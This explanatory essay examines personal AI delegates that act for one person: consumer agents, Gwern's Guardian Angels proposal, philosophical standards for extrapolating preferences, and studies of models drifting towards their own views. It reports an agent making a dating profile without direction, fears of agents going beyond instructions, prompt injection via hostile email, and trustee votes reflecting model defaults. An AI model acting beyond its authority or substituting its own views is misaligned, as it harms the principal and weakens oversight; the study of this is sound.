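# Personal AI delegates that act on one person's extrapolated values

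## What a personal delegate is and what "a more decisive me" asks of it

A personal AI delegate is an AI agent that learns how one person makes decisions and then makes some of them in that person's name. That person is the principal, a term used in law and economics for anyone on whose behalf somebody else acts. The record is all the material the delegate uses to learn about the principal, including messages, past choices, writings and answers to interview questions. A delegate with enough authority can accept a dinner invitation, turn down a contract or agree to a deadline, and the recipient will treat the reply as the principal's own.

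A person's record doesn't settle every question, because people contradict themselves, put decisions off and meet situations unlike any they have faced before. A delegate that has to reply by Friday must decide anyway. Some principals will want help with their indecision and will ask the delegate to act as a more decisive version of them. This is harder than it sounds, because the delegate must stay faithful to the person while departing from how that person behaves.

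### Assistants, twins and delegates

An ordinary AI assistant may remember a user's city or allergies, but it applies the same judgment for everyone. A user who wants it to reply to a job offer has to tell it what to answer, whereas a delegate should be able to work out the answer itself.

Digital twins come closer. A digital twin is a model of something real, such as a patient's heart, that is updated with fresh data so that people can monitor the real thing or try out changes on the model first. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the mind. A cognitive digital twin models a specific person's mental states, dispositions or processes, and people use it to predict or simulate that person or to act as their proxy. Simulating someone is quite different from acting as them, and the paper gives a hypothetical example of each. A clinic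 tests possible treatments on a model of a patient with depression before changing the patient's actual care. A designer builds a copy of herself from her emails, meeting transcripts and earlier project decisions, and the copy drafts replies, negotiates scheduling conflicts and eventually attends low-priority meetings as her.

If a twin only answers questions as a simulation of someone, its mistakes can give the asker a false belief about that person. A delegate acts on its principal's behalf, so its mistakes can leave the principal with an obligation. The designer's colleagues treat her copy as her for routine purposes, and it commits her to deadlines she would have questioned and softens objections she would have stated directly.

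Bonagiri and colleagues propose a scale for this sort of authority. At the low end, a system only makes suggestions. In the middle, it carries out bounded tasks such as booking appointments, and at the high end it can enter accounts, commit to decisions, spend money and disclose information. They measure autonomy separately, as the extent to which a system acts without being asked. They advise granting authority piece by piece, for a stated purpose and with a way to revoke it, so that permission to draft emails doesn't automatically become permission to accept contracts. A delegate that answers job offers needs both permissions.

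### What consumer agents could do by late 2026

Agents with some of this authority reached ordinary consumers in September 2026, when Meta opened Muse to adults in the United States on the 8th. According to Meta (2026), Muse can send email, book travel, fill in forms in a browser, negotiate on the user's behalf and pay at the checkout with a one-time card, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. The user decides which apps it connects to and how much access it has, such as whether it can send mail or only read it. Muse requests the user's approval before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, and a second agent, Sentinel, has to approve anything that goes out to the internet. Users can also inspect a log of everything Muse has done and plans to do.

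OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, for paying ChatGPT users. Kanchwala's *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users* describes agents that run on cloud computers, learn a user's preferences over time and connect to thousands of apps, again with approval controls. In one early trial, the journalist Casey Newton's agent declined a radio show request that conflicted with his schedule, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). The agent acted on his behalf, but it could make this small decision from his calendar without knowing how he feels about radio.

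OpenClaw, a free open-source agent that first appeared in November 2025, runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Its guide, *Personal assistant setup*, begins by warning that the agent may be able to run commands, read and write files, and send messages through WhatsApp and other channels. The agent keeps its information about the user in a folder of plain text files, which include a user profile, a description of the agent's persona and an optional memory file. By default, it runs every thirty minutes, looks for a checklist and decides whether anything needs attention. The guide tells new users to turn off these regular checks until they trust the setup.

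Agents need access to personal data to provide all this help, and some people who understand the products well will not grant it. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz would love the help but does not trust Muse or Dots with his email, banking details or health records. He fears that attackers might exploit the agents or that the agents might go beyond their instructions. The Straits Times' *Your own personal AI agent. What could possibly go wrong?* (2026) points out that a user can ignore a chatbot's poor recommendation, but an agent that misunderstands may have spent the money or cancelled the booking before the user notices.

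An agent can also misunderstand what its user is like. In February 2026 Jack Luo, a computer science student, said that his OpenClaw agent had created a dating profile for him and was screening potential matches without his explicit direction. He said the profile did not reflect him authentically.

These products have much of a delegate's authority, but their picture of the user is closer to a secretary's notes than to a grasp of the user's judgment. When they ask for approval before sending or buying something, the user still makes the decision. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) quotes a more ambitious forecast from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, of an agent for everyone that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about".

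### The Guardian Angels proposal

*Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2025; last revised June 2026), an essay by Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, gives the fullest plan for an agent that knows its user that well. It proposes replacing the single all-purpose chatbot persona with a separate language model for each principal, which emulates that person's personality, values and preferences. The model trains on whatever data exist about the principal, such as emails, chat logs and past sessions, until it can predict what they would say, and it uses those predictions to plan and evaluate. When it is unsure, it asks the principal and trains on the answer, so that the same doubt should not come up twice. The principal's own work shifts to deciding what is worth doing, much like the board of a company whose staff are all AI agents.

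The design responds to Gwern's complaints about current chatbots. He argues that developers train them to have one personality that suits an average preference, and that a user's corrections are lost when the session ends because the model itself does not change. He also finds them bad at imitating him, even though he has published millions of words. The design is also motivated by security, since a chatbot that will follow almost any text can follow instructions in a hostile email. He speculates that a model with a settled identity would treat the same email as something to read, as a person does.

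For practical purposes, Gwern identifies people with their personality, values and preferences, and sets aside their memories and brains. He writes that a model that captures someone's personality, values and preferences deserves as much trust as they place in themselves. This standard is odd for a principal who has come to distrust how they make decisions.

The essay names three principles on which such a system must not compromise:

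- **Enhancement.** A guardian angel amplifies its principal. It must not become a first step towards some third party replacing them.
- **Mental sovereignty.** Nobody should design it to manipulate, control or guide the principal in any way that does not derive from the principal.
- **Self-actualisation.** It should help the principal develop their ideals, morals and personality. A model of someone's average and half-formed preferences would, in Gwern's view, settle for mediocrity.

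The third principle is the most ambitious, and delegation may not have that effect. Bonagiri and colleagues ask whether the copy has added to their designer's capacities or fragmented her agency.

In this scheme, each question to the principal counts against the system, because it marks something the system failed to work out for itself. Gwern wants the system to ask a great many questions at the start and eventually only a few hard ones a day. He does not want the number to reach zero, writing that "a GA [guardian angel] that never asks is not trustworthy".

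Gwern expects to avoid the old problem of value extrapolation, which is the attempt to work out what people would want if they knew more or had thought for longer. There is no agreed method for doing this. His own goal is to become a hundred times more productive as a writer, which he reckons as one to three worthwhile pieces a day, up from less than one good piece a month. He says this "doesn't require solving the AI alignment problem or value extrapolation". A guardian angel serves one person for one lifetime and will not have to oversee millions of superintelligent systems through subjective millennia. Its values may therefore drift a little, as long as they drift slowly, and it can ask the principal when it cannot tell good from bad.

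All of this is still a design, and Gwern rates his confidence in it as "possible". In the summer of 2026 he was exploring the simplest prototype he could think of, an off-the-shelf model that would train further on about a gigabyte of his chat logs, essays and online comments. Few principals could supply a similar amount of text, but he expects later versions to need little or none.

His exemption from value extrapolation also depends on how he plans to use the system. He allows roughly 160 minutes to read, criticise and check each piece before it goes out, so he makes the final judgment himself. He also assumes that he will have an answer when the model asks him something. A principal who wants a more decisive delegate may hope to skip the checking, and may not have an answer ready.

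### Why decisiveness goes beyond imitation

Gwern describes the technical task as learning to "imitate the distribution" of a specific human, which means making choices in the proportions in which that human makes them. This copies the person's hesitation and mistakes too. If someone answers half of their invitations and lets the other half sit until it is too late, a perfect imitator will do the same. A longer record of the person's choices would only make it reproduce that hesitation more exactly.

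Some hesitation only delays an answer. If a man always accepts his sister's invitations after four days of silence, his delegate can be decisive simply by giving the same answer on the first day. But when the person has never settled a matter, the instruction to be decisive doesn't specify which answer to give. A delegate could be more decisive than its principal by accepting every doubtful invitation or by refusing them all, and the principal might not recognise themselves in either. Sending each doubtful case back to the principal would be safer, but they would then face the same hesitation they wanted to avoid.

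So the delegate needs some basis for its answer beyond the frequencies in the record. The obvious candidate is extrapolation, which means inferring what the principal would want under better conditions, such as more information or more time to think. Doing this for one person and an ordinary question, like whether to take a job, is a far smaller task than settling what a superintelligent system should value, but it is the same kind of step. Gwern leans towards it when he hopes for output of which the principal would say "that is what I would have said—but better". In an essay, "better" can mean that the model did more research or worked more patiently while keeping the author's aims. When the output is a yes or a no, a better answer may be the opposite of the principal's.

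### Mara's sixty offers

Mara, a hypothetical freelance translator, has received 60 job offers. She accepted 24 (40%), declined 12 (20%) and let 24 (40%) lapse without replying.

She has now told her delegate to answer offers "as me, but more decisive". A delegate that imitated her exactly would keep letting about two in five offers expire. When a new offer arrives, what should the delegate reply, and should it ask her first?

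## Choose what the delegate should be faithful to

The right reply to Mara's next job offer depends on what her delegate is meant to be faithful to. It could follow the words she has just typed. It could do what she would probably have done, what she would want if she knew more about the job, or what she would still want after thinking it over properly. Or it could do whatever it judges to be good for her. Its builders have to choose among these standards before training or testing it, because a delegate that meets one perfectly can do badly by the others.

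### Five standards and one bet

The five usually call for the same action, and a delegate that only reorders printer paper will never have to choose among them. They call for different actions for someone like Owen, a hypothetical principal who is addicted to online sports betting and whose delegate can pay from his bank account. At eleven one Saturday night, an hour after losing $300, Owen tells it to put $200 on a late match. His record contains about 400 bets, many placed late at night, straight after a loss. It also contains a message he sent his brother one quiet morning in January, saying he wanted to be rid of the whole habit. He has never added up his losses, which come to $9,000 for the year.

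| Standard | What the delegate tries to do | What it does about the $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Present instructions | Carry out what Owen is asking for now | Places the bet |
| Predicted behaviour | Do what Owen would most probably do | Places the bet, and another if it loses, whether or not he asks |
| Informed preferences | Do what Owen would want if he knew the relevant facts | Perhaps places a smaller bet, or the same bet at better odds |
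| Reflective preferences | Do what Owen would still want after informed and unpressured thought | Holds the money back |
| Best interests | Do what the delegate judges to be good for Owen | Holds the money back, and may close his betting account |

Following present instructions keeps Owen in charge. He can see what he asked for and whether he got it, and nobody has to theorise about his mind. The weakness is that instructions don't cover every situation, and Mara's doesn't cover what to do when an actual offer arrives.

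Predicting behaviour fills that gap, and it is the easiest standard to check, because a tester can hold back some of the principal's real choices and see whether the delegate predicts them. This standard also leaves little room for the designer's opinions about how people should live. But a delegate that followed it would repeat Owen's worst habit on his behalf, even while he slept.

The case for informed preferences starts from the fact that people often want things because they are mistaken about them. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes a woman who is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible. Correcting her mistake does not impose anyone else's values on her. But a person can know the facts and still have a craving. Owen might regret the $9,000 and still ask for better odds.

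To find Owen's reflective preferences, the delegate would ask what he would still want on a calm morning, with the figures in front of him and no match about to start. When Owen's desires conflict, the delegate would then act on the one he himself endorses. This approach also best fits Mara's request, since she wants help getting past her hesitation and has not asked for new values. But nobody can observe a reflective preference directly, so the delegate has to infer it and may get it wrong.

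Acting on best interests makes sense because a delegate may know far more than its principal about contract law or drug interactions. People hire solicitors and doctors for the same reason. This standard differs from reflective preferences in who makes the final decision. Suppose a second man also bets, has thought hard about it and accepts his losses as the price of an enjoyable evening. A delegate that follows his reflective preferences places his bet, but one that follows its own view of his interests may refuse. The two standards also differ over generosity. A woman may decide, after careful thought, to lend her savings to a sister who will probably never repay her. Sobel points out that philosophers who define a person's good by that person's informed desires must leave room for such self-sacrifice, and that they have found it hard to say which desires to exclude.

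### Desires that a person disowns

Owen's January message differs in kind from his bets because in it he takes a position on one of his own appetites. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt supplied the standard vocabulary for this and built an account of free will on it in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Sider summarises the terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as place a bet. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A person's will is the desire that actually moves them to act, and a second-order volition is the wish for a particular desire to be one's will.

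Wanting to have a desire is different from wanting to act on it. A novelist writing about a gambler may want to feel the urge to play roulette so that she can describe it, but have no wish to play. (Frankfurt's own example is a doctor who treats drug addicts and is curious about their craving.) The novelist has a second-order desire to want to gamble, but no second-order volition in favour of gambling. A delegate that read her notebooks and mistook the first for the second would open a gambling account she doesn't want.

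Frankfurt contrasts two addicts. The unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. The wanton addict has conflicting desires too, but doesn't care which one he acts on. Judging by his message, Owen is an unwilling addict, and a delegate that places his bet helps him act faster on the desire he wants to resist.

Second-order volitions can also be foolish. Mara may wish that she did not enjoy translating advertisements because a teacher once sneered at them, and the enjoyment may deserve more weight than the wish. She may also be something of a wanton on many questions, with no view on whether, for example, her desire for money should prevail over her desire for free evenings. On those questions, her delegate has no second-order volition to follow.

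Philosophers also dispute whether addicts are as divided as Frankfurt's picture implies. Savulescu and Foddy's *A Liberal Account of Addiction* challenges the claim that addiction compromises a person's self-control. As the philosopher Stephen Kershnar summarizes their view, addictive desires are just strong, regular appetites, and we do not know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying them. If they are right, the delegate would not be justified in dismissing Owen's 400 bets and treating his one message as what he really values. It would need to know more, such as whether he has tried to block the betting sites or has asked anyone to hold his money.

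### The ideal adviser

Frankfurt's method works with desires the person already has. The philosopher Peter Railton instead asks what a better-informed version of the person would recommend. His 1986 essay "Moral Realism", reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (Railton, 2003), describes an actual person, A, and an idealized version of him, A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances. Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's actual position. Roughly, whatever satisfies the interests A+ would identify this way is good for A.

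Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated and does not know it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows all this, would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. Lonnie-Plus also takes into account how unappealing Lonnie will find them.

Railton doesn't ask what A+ wants for himself, because the answer can be useless to A. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a blog post, names the error that Railton's wording is designed to avoid. The conditional fallacy is defining a thing by what would happen under some condition, when the condition would itself change the thing. For example, A+ has no desire to look anything up because he already knows everything, but that doesn't mean A should stop learning.

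A delegate can easily make this error because it has some of the advantages of A+. It reads a contract in seconds and never gets tired. If it asks what a tireless and better-informed Mara would do, it may accept a 300-page manual due on Monday, which the actual Mara would have to translate over a weekend with a bad back. Similarly, a version of Owen with perfect self-control might happily place one small bet and stop. But he would want no bet if he were the real Owen at eleven at night, because he knows the first bet would lead to more.

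Railton also thinks that people come to want what is good for them largely by trial and error. In his story, Lonnie gives in and drinks the milk, feels worse, and then buys 7-Up because he recognises the sign. By the next morning he has recovered. After several such trips he develops a taste for clear drinks when he is ill abroad, and he need never find out why they work. Railton predicts that people will ordinarily judge their own interests better than third parties do, and will get better at it with experience. If he is right, a delegate should be slow to put its own view of the principal's interests first. It should also let some small mistakes happen, since Lonnie would have learned nothing if someone had quietly swapped his drink. Railton allows that this learning can fail for a whole lifetime, and it may well fail in gambling, where bad decisions often pay.

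### Objections to the ideal self

Several philosophers doubt that there is one fully informed self to consult. Richard Brandt defined a person's good by what they would want after vividly taking in all the relevant facts. In *Brandt's Definition of Good*, Velleman (1988) objects that the same facts can move a person differently depending on how someone presents them. Owen's $9,000 can also be described as about $25 a day, or as the holiday his daughter did not have. All of these descriptions are accurate, but the one a delegate picks may determine what it concludes Owen would want.

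Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. To compare the lives open to someone, the adviser must know what living each one is like, and some lives can only be experienced in ignorance of the others. An adviser who remembers a hundred other lives can't experience life as someone who grew up in a closed religious community and never imagined leaving. Erasing those memories would make the experience possible, but would leave no one able to compare the lives.

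Even a single, coherent adviser might be too strange to listen to. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, Connie Rosati argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Anyone who could absorb complete information about every possible life would have a mind very unlike Mara's, and Mara could reasonably ask why this stranger's wishes for her should count. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* traces desire-based theories of a person's good to the same intuition, that we should not judge a life by aims completely alien to the person living it. Sobel adds that the adviser might see the actual person's limited life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that it was not worth living. Railton's wording helps somewhat, since his adviser must imagine being in A's position, but the wishes still belong to A+.

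In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asks what justifies correcting a person's desires. As Sobel sets out the argument, Enoch compares desires to a watch. Checking the battery makes sense because the watch may show the wrong time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be correct and checking the battery would be pointless. Enoch applies this reasoning to the view that desires make things good for people. If they do, there is nothing to correct. If corrected desires are only a better guide to what is good, then something other than desire makes it good.

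Sobel replies that information gives people a more accurate idea of what an option would be like. To find out which ice cream a person likes best, a tester has them cleanse their palate between tastes and varies the order of the flavours. These precautions make sense even if the tester doesn't know the right answer in advance. Enoch concedes that his argument does little damage to philosophers who offer the theory as a reform of our ordinary thinking about value, and he has answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025) argues that Railton can't easily achieve all his goals, which include basing value on natural facts and giving it some force for the individual. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith concludes that our hypothetical selves can't tell us what to value unless we choose to let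 them.

Carlsmith's condition suits a delegate rather well, because Mara has chosen to make hers more decisive than she is. Her choice gives the delegate a reason to depart from her behaviour, whatever makes things good in general. The other objections are strongest when the choice is between whole ways of life, whereas deciding whether to translate a cookery book by March involves few facts and no exotic experiences. The delegate can consider what Mara would decide if she knew the facts relevant to the offer but her abilities and circumstances stayed the same. It can also borrow from the ice-cream test by considering the offer under several fair descriptions. If the likely answer changes with the description, Mara has no settled reflective preference about the offer, and the delegate should not claim to have found one.

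### Burke's trustee and the instructed delegate

Politicians have argued for centuries about a similar choice, whether to act as a delegate or a trustee. Political theorists use "delegate" more narrowly than builders of AI agents do, to mean a representative who votes as the constituents would. A trustee follows his own judgment of what is best. Edmund Burke defended the trustee in a 1774 speech to the electors of Bristol, telling them that a representative owes them his judgment and that "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion".

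Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, turned this into an experiment with four language models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. They had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters, each with a detailed biography. The models voted on ten policies about contested subjects, such as abortion, immigration and the minimum wage, and five about subjects on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and free trade. Each policy also had a reversed wording. In the instructed-delegate condition, a model predicted how the voter would vote.

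Under the trustee condition, the model scored how well off the voter would be, from 0 to 100, if the policy passed and if it failed, and a formula turned the scores into a vote. One version used a score for each five-year period over thirty years and added them up like this:

U(α) = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

All six periods count equally when α is 1, and only the first five years count when α is 0. The other version took a weighted average of one short-term and one long-term score. In both versions, the trustee voted yes if the total for yes was higher.

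One of the invented voters, Maria, is a Republican who cares for her elderly parents. Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. When it instead scored how each vote would affect her welfare, yes got 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, while no got 75 in the short term and 50 in the long term. The trustee therefore votes yes if the long term gets more than half the weight. Maria's biography doesn't determine that weight, so whoever sets it decides how the trustee votes for her.

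Fulay and colleagues also recorded each model's default view of every policy. On the contested policies, trustee votes that favoured the long term were much closer to that default than the predicted votes were.

| Model | Predicted votes that matched the model's default | Trustee votes that matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
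| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

The shift varied widely between groups of voters. Agreement with the models' defaults rose from 19% to nearly 62% among Republicans but fell from 92% to 86% among Democrats. It rose from 54% to 76% among voters with incomes under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% among those with incomes over $100,000. A principal who already shares most of the model's views would hardly notice that the delegate had become a trustee.

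On the subjects with an expert consensus, the trustee looked better. Average support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to almost 100%, and Republican voters' agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87%. GPT-4o mini was an exception, because its scores changed with the wording of the questions on tariffs and genetically modified food. Fulay and colleagues read the overall pattern as a trade-off between better-informed decisions and bias. But the models' defaults generally matched the expert view on these subjects, so the trustee votes were again moving towards those defaults. The experiment can't separate good judgment on the voter's behalf from the model's bias towards its own defaults. The voters are also fictional, so no one can ask them whether the predictions were right or whether they would have welcomed a trustee.

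All four models are old, but the two larger ones generally showed a wider gap between predicted and trustee votes, so there is no reason to assume that more capable models won't have the problem.

There are signs of a similar pull on a platform with real users. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents join debates on behalf of absent people. Some agents wrote opinions from what they had already stored about their user, while others first interviewed the user about the topic. The opinions written without an interview were more alike, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649, where 1 is the closest match. In one debate, 36 of 54 such opinions began with the same words. Agents with longer user profiles did not write more distinctive opinions. Only 33 opinions came from interviews, and similar opinions can still be faithful. Still, Low and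 colleagues suspect that the opinions reflected the model's own leanings instead of the user's.

### Reaching the same outcome

A representative can also be faithful to the result a person would have achieved, without copying what they would have said. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) define representation this way in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*. They argue that matching a person's every utterance is too strict a test, because some differences in wording change nothing, and also too lax, because small differences can build up over several rounds of discussion. They instead measure how much the average score of the group's decision changes when the representative replaces the real person, and take the largest gap across all the decision procedures and scoring methods under consideration.

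Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on data from 2,290 people in the United Kingdom who had discussed divisive political questions in groups of three to five. Each participant wrote an opinion, a mediating AI drafted a consensus statement, the participants criticised it and the AI revised it. The researchers trained two language models, one with a billion parameters and one with 30 billion, to write the criticism in a participant's place. One participant had accepted a wealth tax but warned that the rich would leave if it were too severe. The smaller model wrote only that it agreed with the draft, while the larger one also wrote that the tax should not be so severe as to drive people away.

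When untrained models replaced the participants, the final statements scored clearly worse for those participants. When trained models replaced them, the scores fell little or not at all. But replacing a single participant with either kind of model made little difference to how closely the final statement resembled the original, apparently because the mediator ignored outlying criticism. A poor representative can therefore pass an outcome test if the person it replaces had little influence. Another model produced the scores, and Jarrett and colleagues say fidelity is best grounded in people's own endorsement, which they did not test. They built their representatives for simulation and do not propose them as substitutes for accountable humans.

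Under this definition, Mara's delegate can write "Thanks, I'll take it" where she would have written three paragraphs, as long as she ends up with the same contract. If a client of ten years takes the short reply as coldness and sends her less work, then the style was part of the outcome. The definition is also still about behaviour, because Jarrett and colleagues aim at the result the person would have reached unaided, and Mara often lets offers lapse.

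### Why a copy need not be an ally

Gwern gives a different reason for trusting a delegate that resembles its principal. He argues that a guardian angel is the principal's ally by definition because it shares the principal's values and goals. This argument works for wishes about the world at large. If Mara wants someone to clean up the local river, an exact copy of her wants it too, and they can work on it together.

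Wishes about oneself are different, because a person and her delegate can have the same wish in one sense and be rivals because of it. Kant mocked the harmony of two rival kings by having one declare that he wanted just what his brother wanted, namely Milan. Mara wants her own name on the title page of the book she translates, and a delegate that copied this wish exactly would want its own name there. The record also doesn't settle who "I" is. Mara's messages are full of sentences like "I need to protect my time", and a delegate that applied this one to itself would guard its own working hours and forward the tedious emails to her.

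The obvious fix is to have all such wishes refer to Mara by name, so that the delegate wants Mara to have the credit, the money and the free weekend. This is a sensible design, but the delegate is no longer a copy of Mara, because it looks after someone else rather than itself. Its designers had to decide to make it loyal to her, since likeness alone would not have done so. Similarly, Railton's adviser is helpful because Railton has him answer on A's behalf.

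People do not reliably act in their own interest. Owen breaks promises he makes to himself, and a faithful copy of him with access to his bank account would break them faster. A high score for resemblance is therefore no evidence of loyalty, and a builder has to specify and test loyalty separately. This does not imply that a delegate that drafts emails will try to take its principal's job.

### Which standard for which decision

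The delegate should usually follow the principal's present instructions when they are clear and the principal can undo the result. If Mara tells her delegate to decline a job, it should decline, even if, judging by her record, she would normally accept. Predicted behaviour is a suitable guide for routine matters, such as how formally to address a client, when the principal acts consistently and doesn't object to the habit.

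Informed preferences suit decisions where the person's goal is clear but they lack a relevant fact. Mara may accept every legal translation job at a fair rate, but she has not read the clause in this contract that gives her unlimited liability for errors. The delegate has read it, and should act as she would if she knew about it. Reflective preferences are a better guide when her desires conflict or when she will live with the result for years. The delegate needs some sign that she has done part of the reflecting herself before using reflective preferences.

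The delegate's own view of her interests has the narrowest use. The delegate can rely on it in an emergency when nobody can reach her, or on a technical question that she has handed over and that experts have settled, such as whether two medicines are safe together. On contested questions, the voting experiment gives good reason to fear that the delegate's judgment of "what is best for her" will reflect the model's existing views.

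The principal can make these assignments in advance. In *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, Schrage argues that an agent always sides with one version of a person against another, and by default with whoever is typing. He proposes that the principal write a charter setting out the agent's purpose, its limits and the conditions for overriding it. The charter has authority because the principal wrote it after deliberation and at some distance from temptation. In his example, a finance chief has told her agent to flag any contract renewal that costs over 5% more, and at eleven at night she orders it to push one through. The agent records the conflict and brings it to her attention instead of obeying or refusing. That works for a renewal that can wait until morning. Owen's match kicks off in fifteen minutes, so a pause would have the same effect as a refusal, and he would have to specify in his charter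 whether he wants one.

Mara's one-line instruction already narrows what the delegate should be faithful to. "As me" rules out the delegate's own view of her interests, and "more decisive" rules out copying her silences. When an offer lacks only a fact, the delegate can supply it and answer as she would. For offers like the 24 she let lapse, it would have to know what her silence meant. She may have been avoiding the awkwardness of saying no, or she may have wanted the work and lost her nerve, and the number of lapsed offers is consistent with both explanations.

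## Collect a record and question the person

Mara's emails might show why she let 24 offers lapse. An unsent draft that begins "I'd love to" would suggest she lost her nerve, while a complaint to a friend about a pushy client would suggest she never wanted the job. If there is no such evidence, the delegate has to ask her. So the delegate's builder has to decide what to gather, how to get it into a model and which questions to ask her.

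### What to collect

Messages are the obvious place to start because people write many of them and often give their reasons. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Turing Test*, used 72,652 of one volunteer's private messages from about ten years, after removing bare acknowledgements and similar filler. Such an archive also contains many messages from other people. Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *IMPersona*, used only conversations with partners who had consented. Commercial assistants now connect to message archives too. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, note that the strongest public objection to one such release was that the people at the other end of the conversations had never agreed to it.

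Essays, journals and long letters contain fewer words, but people put more thought into them. A builder can learn more about Mara's principles from a blog post on why she refuses gambling adverts than from a year of scheduling emails. But she wrote the post for readers, and may have made herself sound firmer than she is.

Logged choices show what she did when something was at stake. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared choices with written instructions. In the study, 267 American adults chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. They later made 13 new, similar choices. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74% of the new choices from the old ones and 71% from the prompts. It needed only two of the old choices to predict as well as it did from a prompt.

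The participants mainly had trouble putting their preferences into words, since prompts that an AI wrote in the same setting did about as well as the choices. Results also varied widely between people. Choices worked better for about half of the participants, prompts worked better for about a quarter, and the two tied for the rest. When Ellis and Huang asked participants which of the two they wanted their agent to use, they picked the better one no more often than chance. A builder should therefore collect both from Mara and test which predicts her better, instead of relying on her pick. Her log should also include the options she turned down and what she knew at the time.

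Screen recordings capture things nobody writes down, such as opening an offer five times without answering it. The software in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) takes a screenshot when the user types or clicks, and a model that can read images describes it in text. For *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026), Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues collected a month of phone use from 20 people. Their software labelled over 360,000 actions in 1,800 hours of screen time.

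### Why daily life is a poor sample

Most of those actions reveal very little about a person's values. In one example from Shaikh and colleagues, a user snoozes an alarm at 7:00, 7:01 and 7:02. After a month of this, it would be easy to predict what the user will do the next morning, but nobody could tell whether they would move abroad for work.

Gwern calls this the "curse of exploration". People spend little of their time doing unusual things, so further days of passive recording soon add almost nothing. Suppose 50 of Mara's 60 offers were for manuals and brochures at her usual rate. Her delegate could become very good at predicting how she responds to those offers, but it still couldn't predict what she would do if a politician she despises offered her a year's income to translate his memoirs.

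The remedy is to ask the person about situations that have not come up. Gwern points out that even a party game or a short questionnaire can reveal things about a friend that years of ordinary contact did not. He also thinks the ways people differ are fairly simple to describe, so a principal may not need to write millions of words if the delegate collects the right ones.

Answers to hypothetical questions can also mislead, because people do not always do what they say they would. In their paper on *VISTA*, a system that infers a person's values from survey answers, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) warn that stated values are only modestly related to behaviour. Attitudes predict behaviour best when the question is as specific as the act. Asking Mara "Would you give up a weekend to help a client of ten years who has always paid late?" is therefore better than asking "Do you value loyalty?"

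### Prompt, archive or fine-tuning

The simplest way to use a record is to put a profile of the person in the model's prompt, as OpenClaw does with its text files. Mara can read such a profile and correct it, but a profile short enough to read leaves out most of what there is to know about her.

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) tested whether models predict a person's survey answers better from that person's raw earlier questions and answers or from a written summary of them. The study used data on 500 people from a long-running German household survey. Three open-weight models predicted each person's answers to 183 other questions, with partial credit for near misses. When the prompt covered all 728 available questions, every model did better with the raw answers. Without a reasoning step, the gain ranged from 0.3 points (75.9% to 76.2%) to 9.8 points (65.7% to 75.5%).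 With only a quarter of the questions, the summary was sometimes better. One model scored 65 to 66% with no personal information, so a good part of any such score comes from predicting how people usually answer.

Retrieval keeps the whole record in an archive. For each new task, software searches the archive for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. This works well when the connection between the task and a passage is easy to spot. But if Mara told her brother that she would never again work with a certain editor, without naming the publisher, a search for the publisher will miss that message. Gwern similarly objects that retrieval struggles when nobody knows what to search for.

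Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on the record. A builder can do this once or continually. Gwern favours a continual version called dynamic evaluation. The model predicts the next stretch of Mara's text, the software compares the prediction with what she wrote, and a small training step adjusts the model before it moves on. A correction she makes on Monday can then affect Tuesday's answers without taking up room in the prompt.

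Continual training can make a model lose older abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Gwern considers this largely solved for large models if the builder mixes in a little general text. He is more worried that models use a fact less flexibly after training on it than when it is in the prompt. A model trained on "A is B" may fail to work out that B is A. Similarly, a model trained on Mara's remark "August is for my kids" may reproduce her phrasing and still accept a deadline of 20 August. He suggests also training on paraphrases of each fact and on questions and answers about it.

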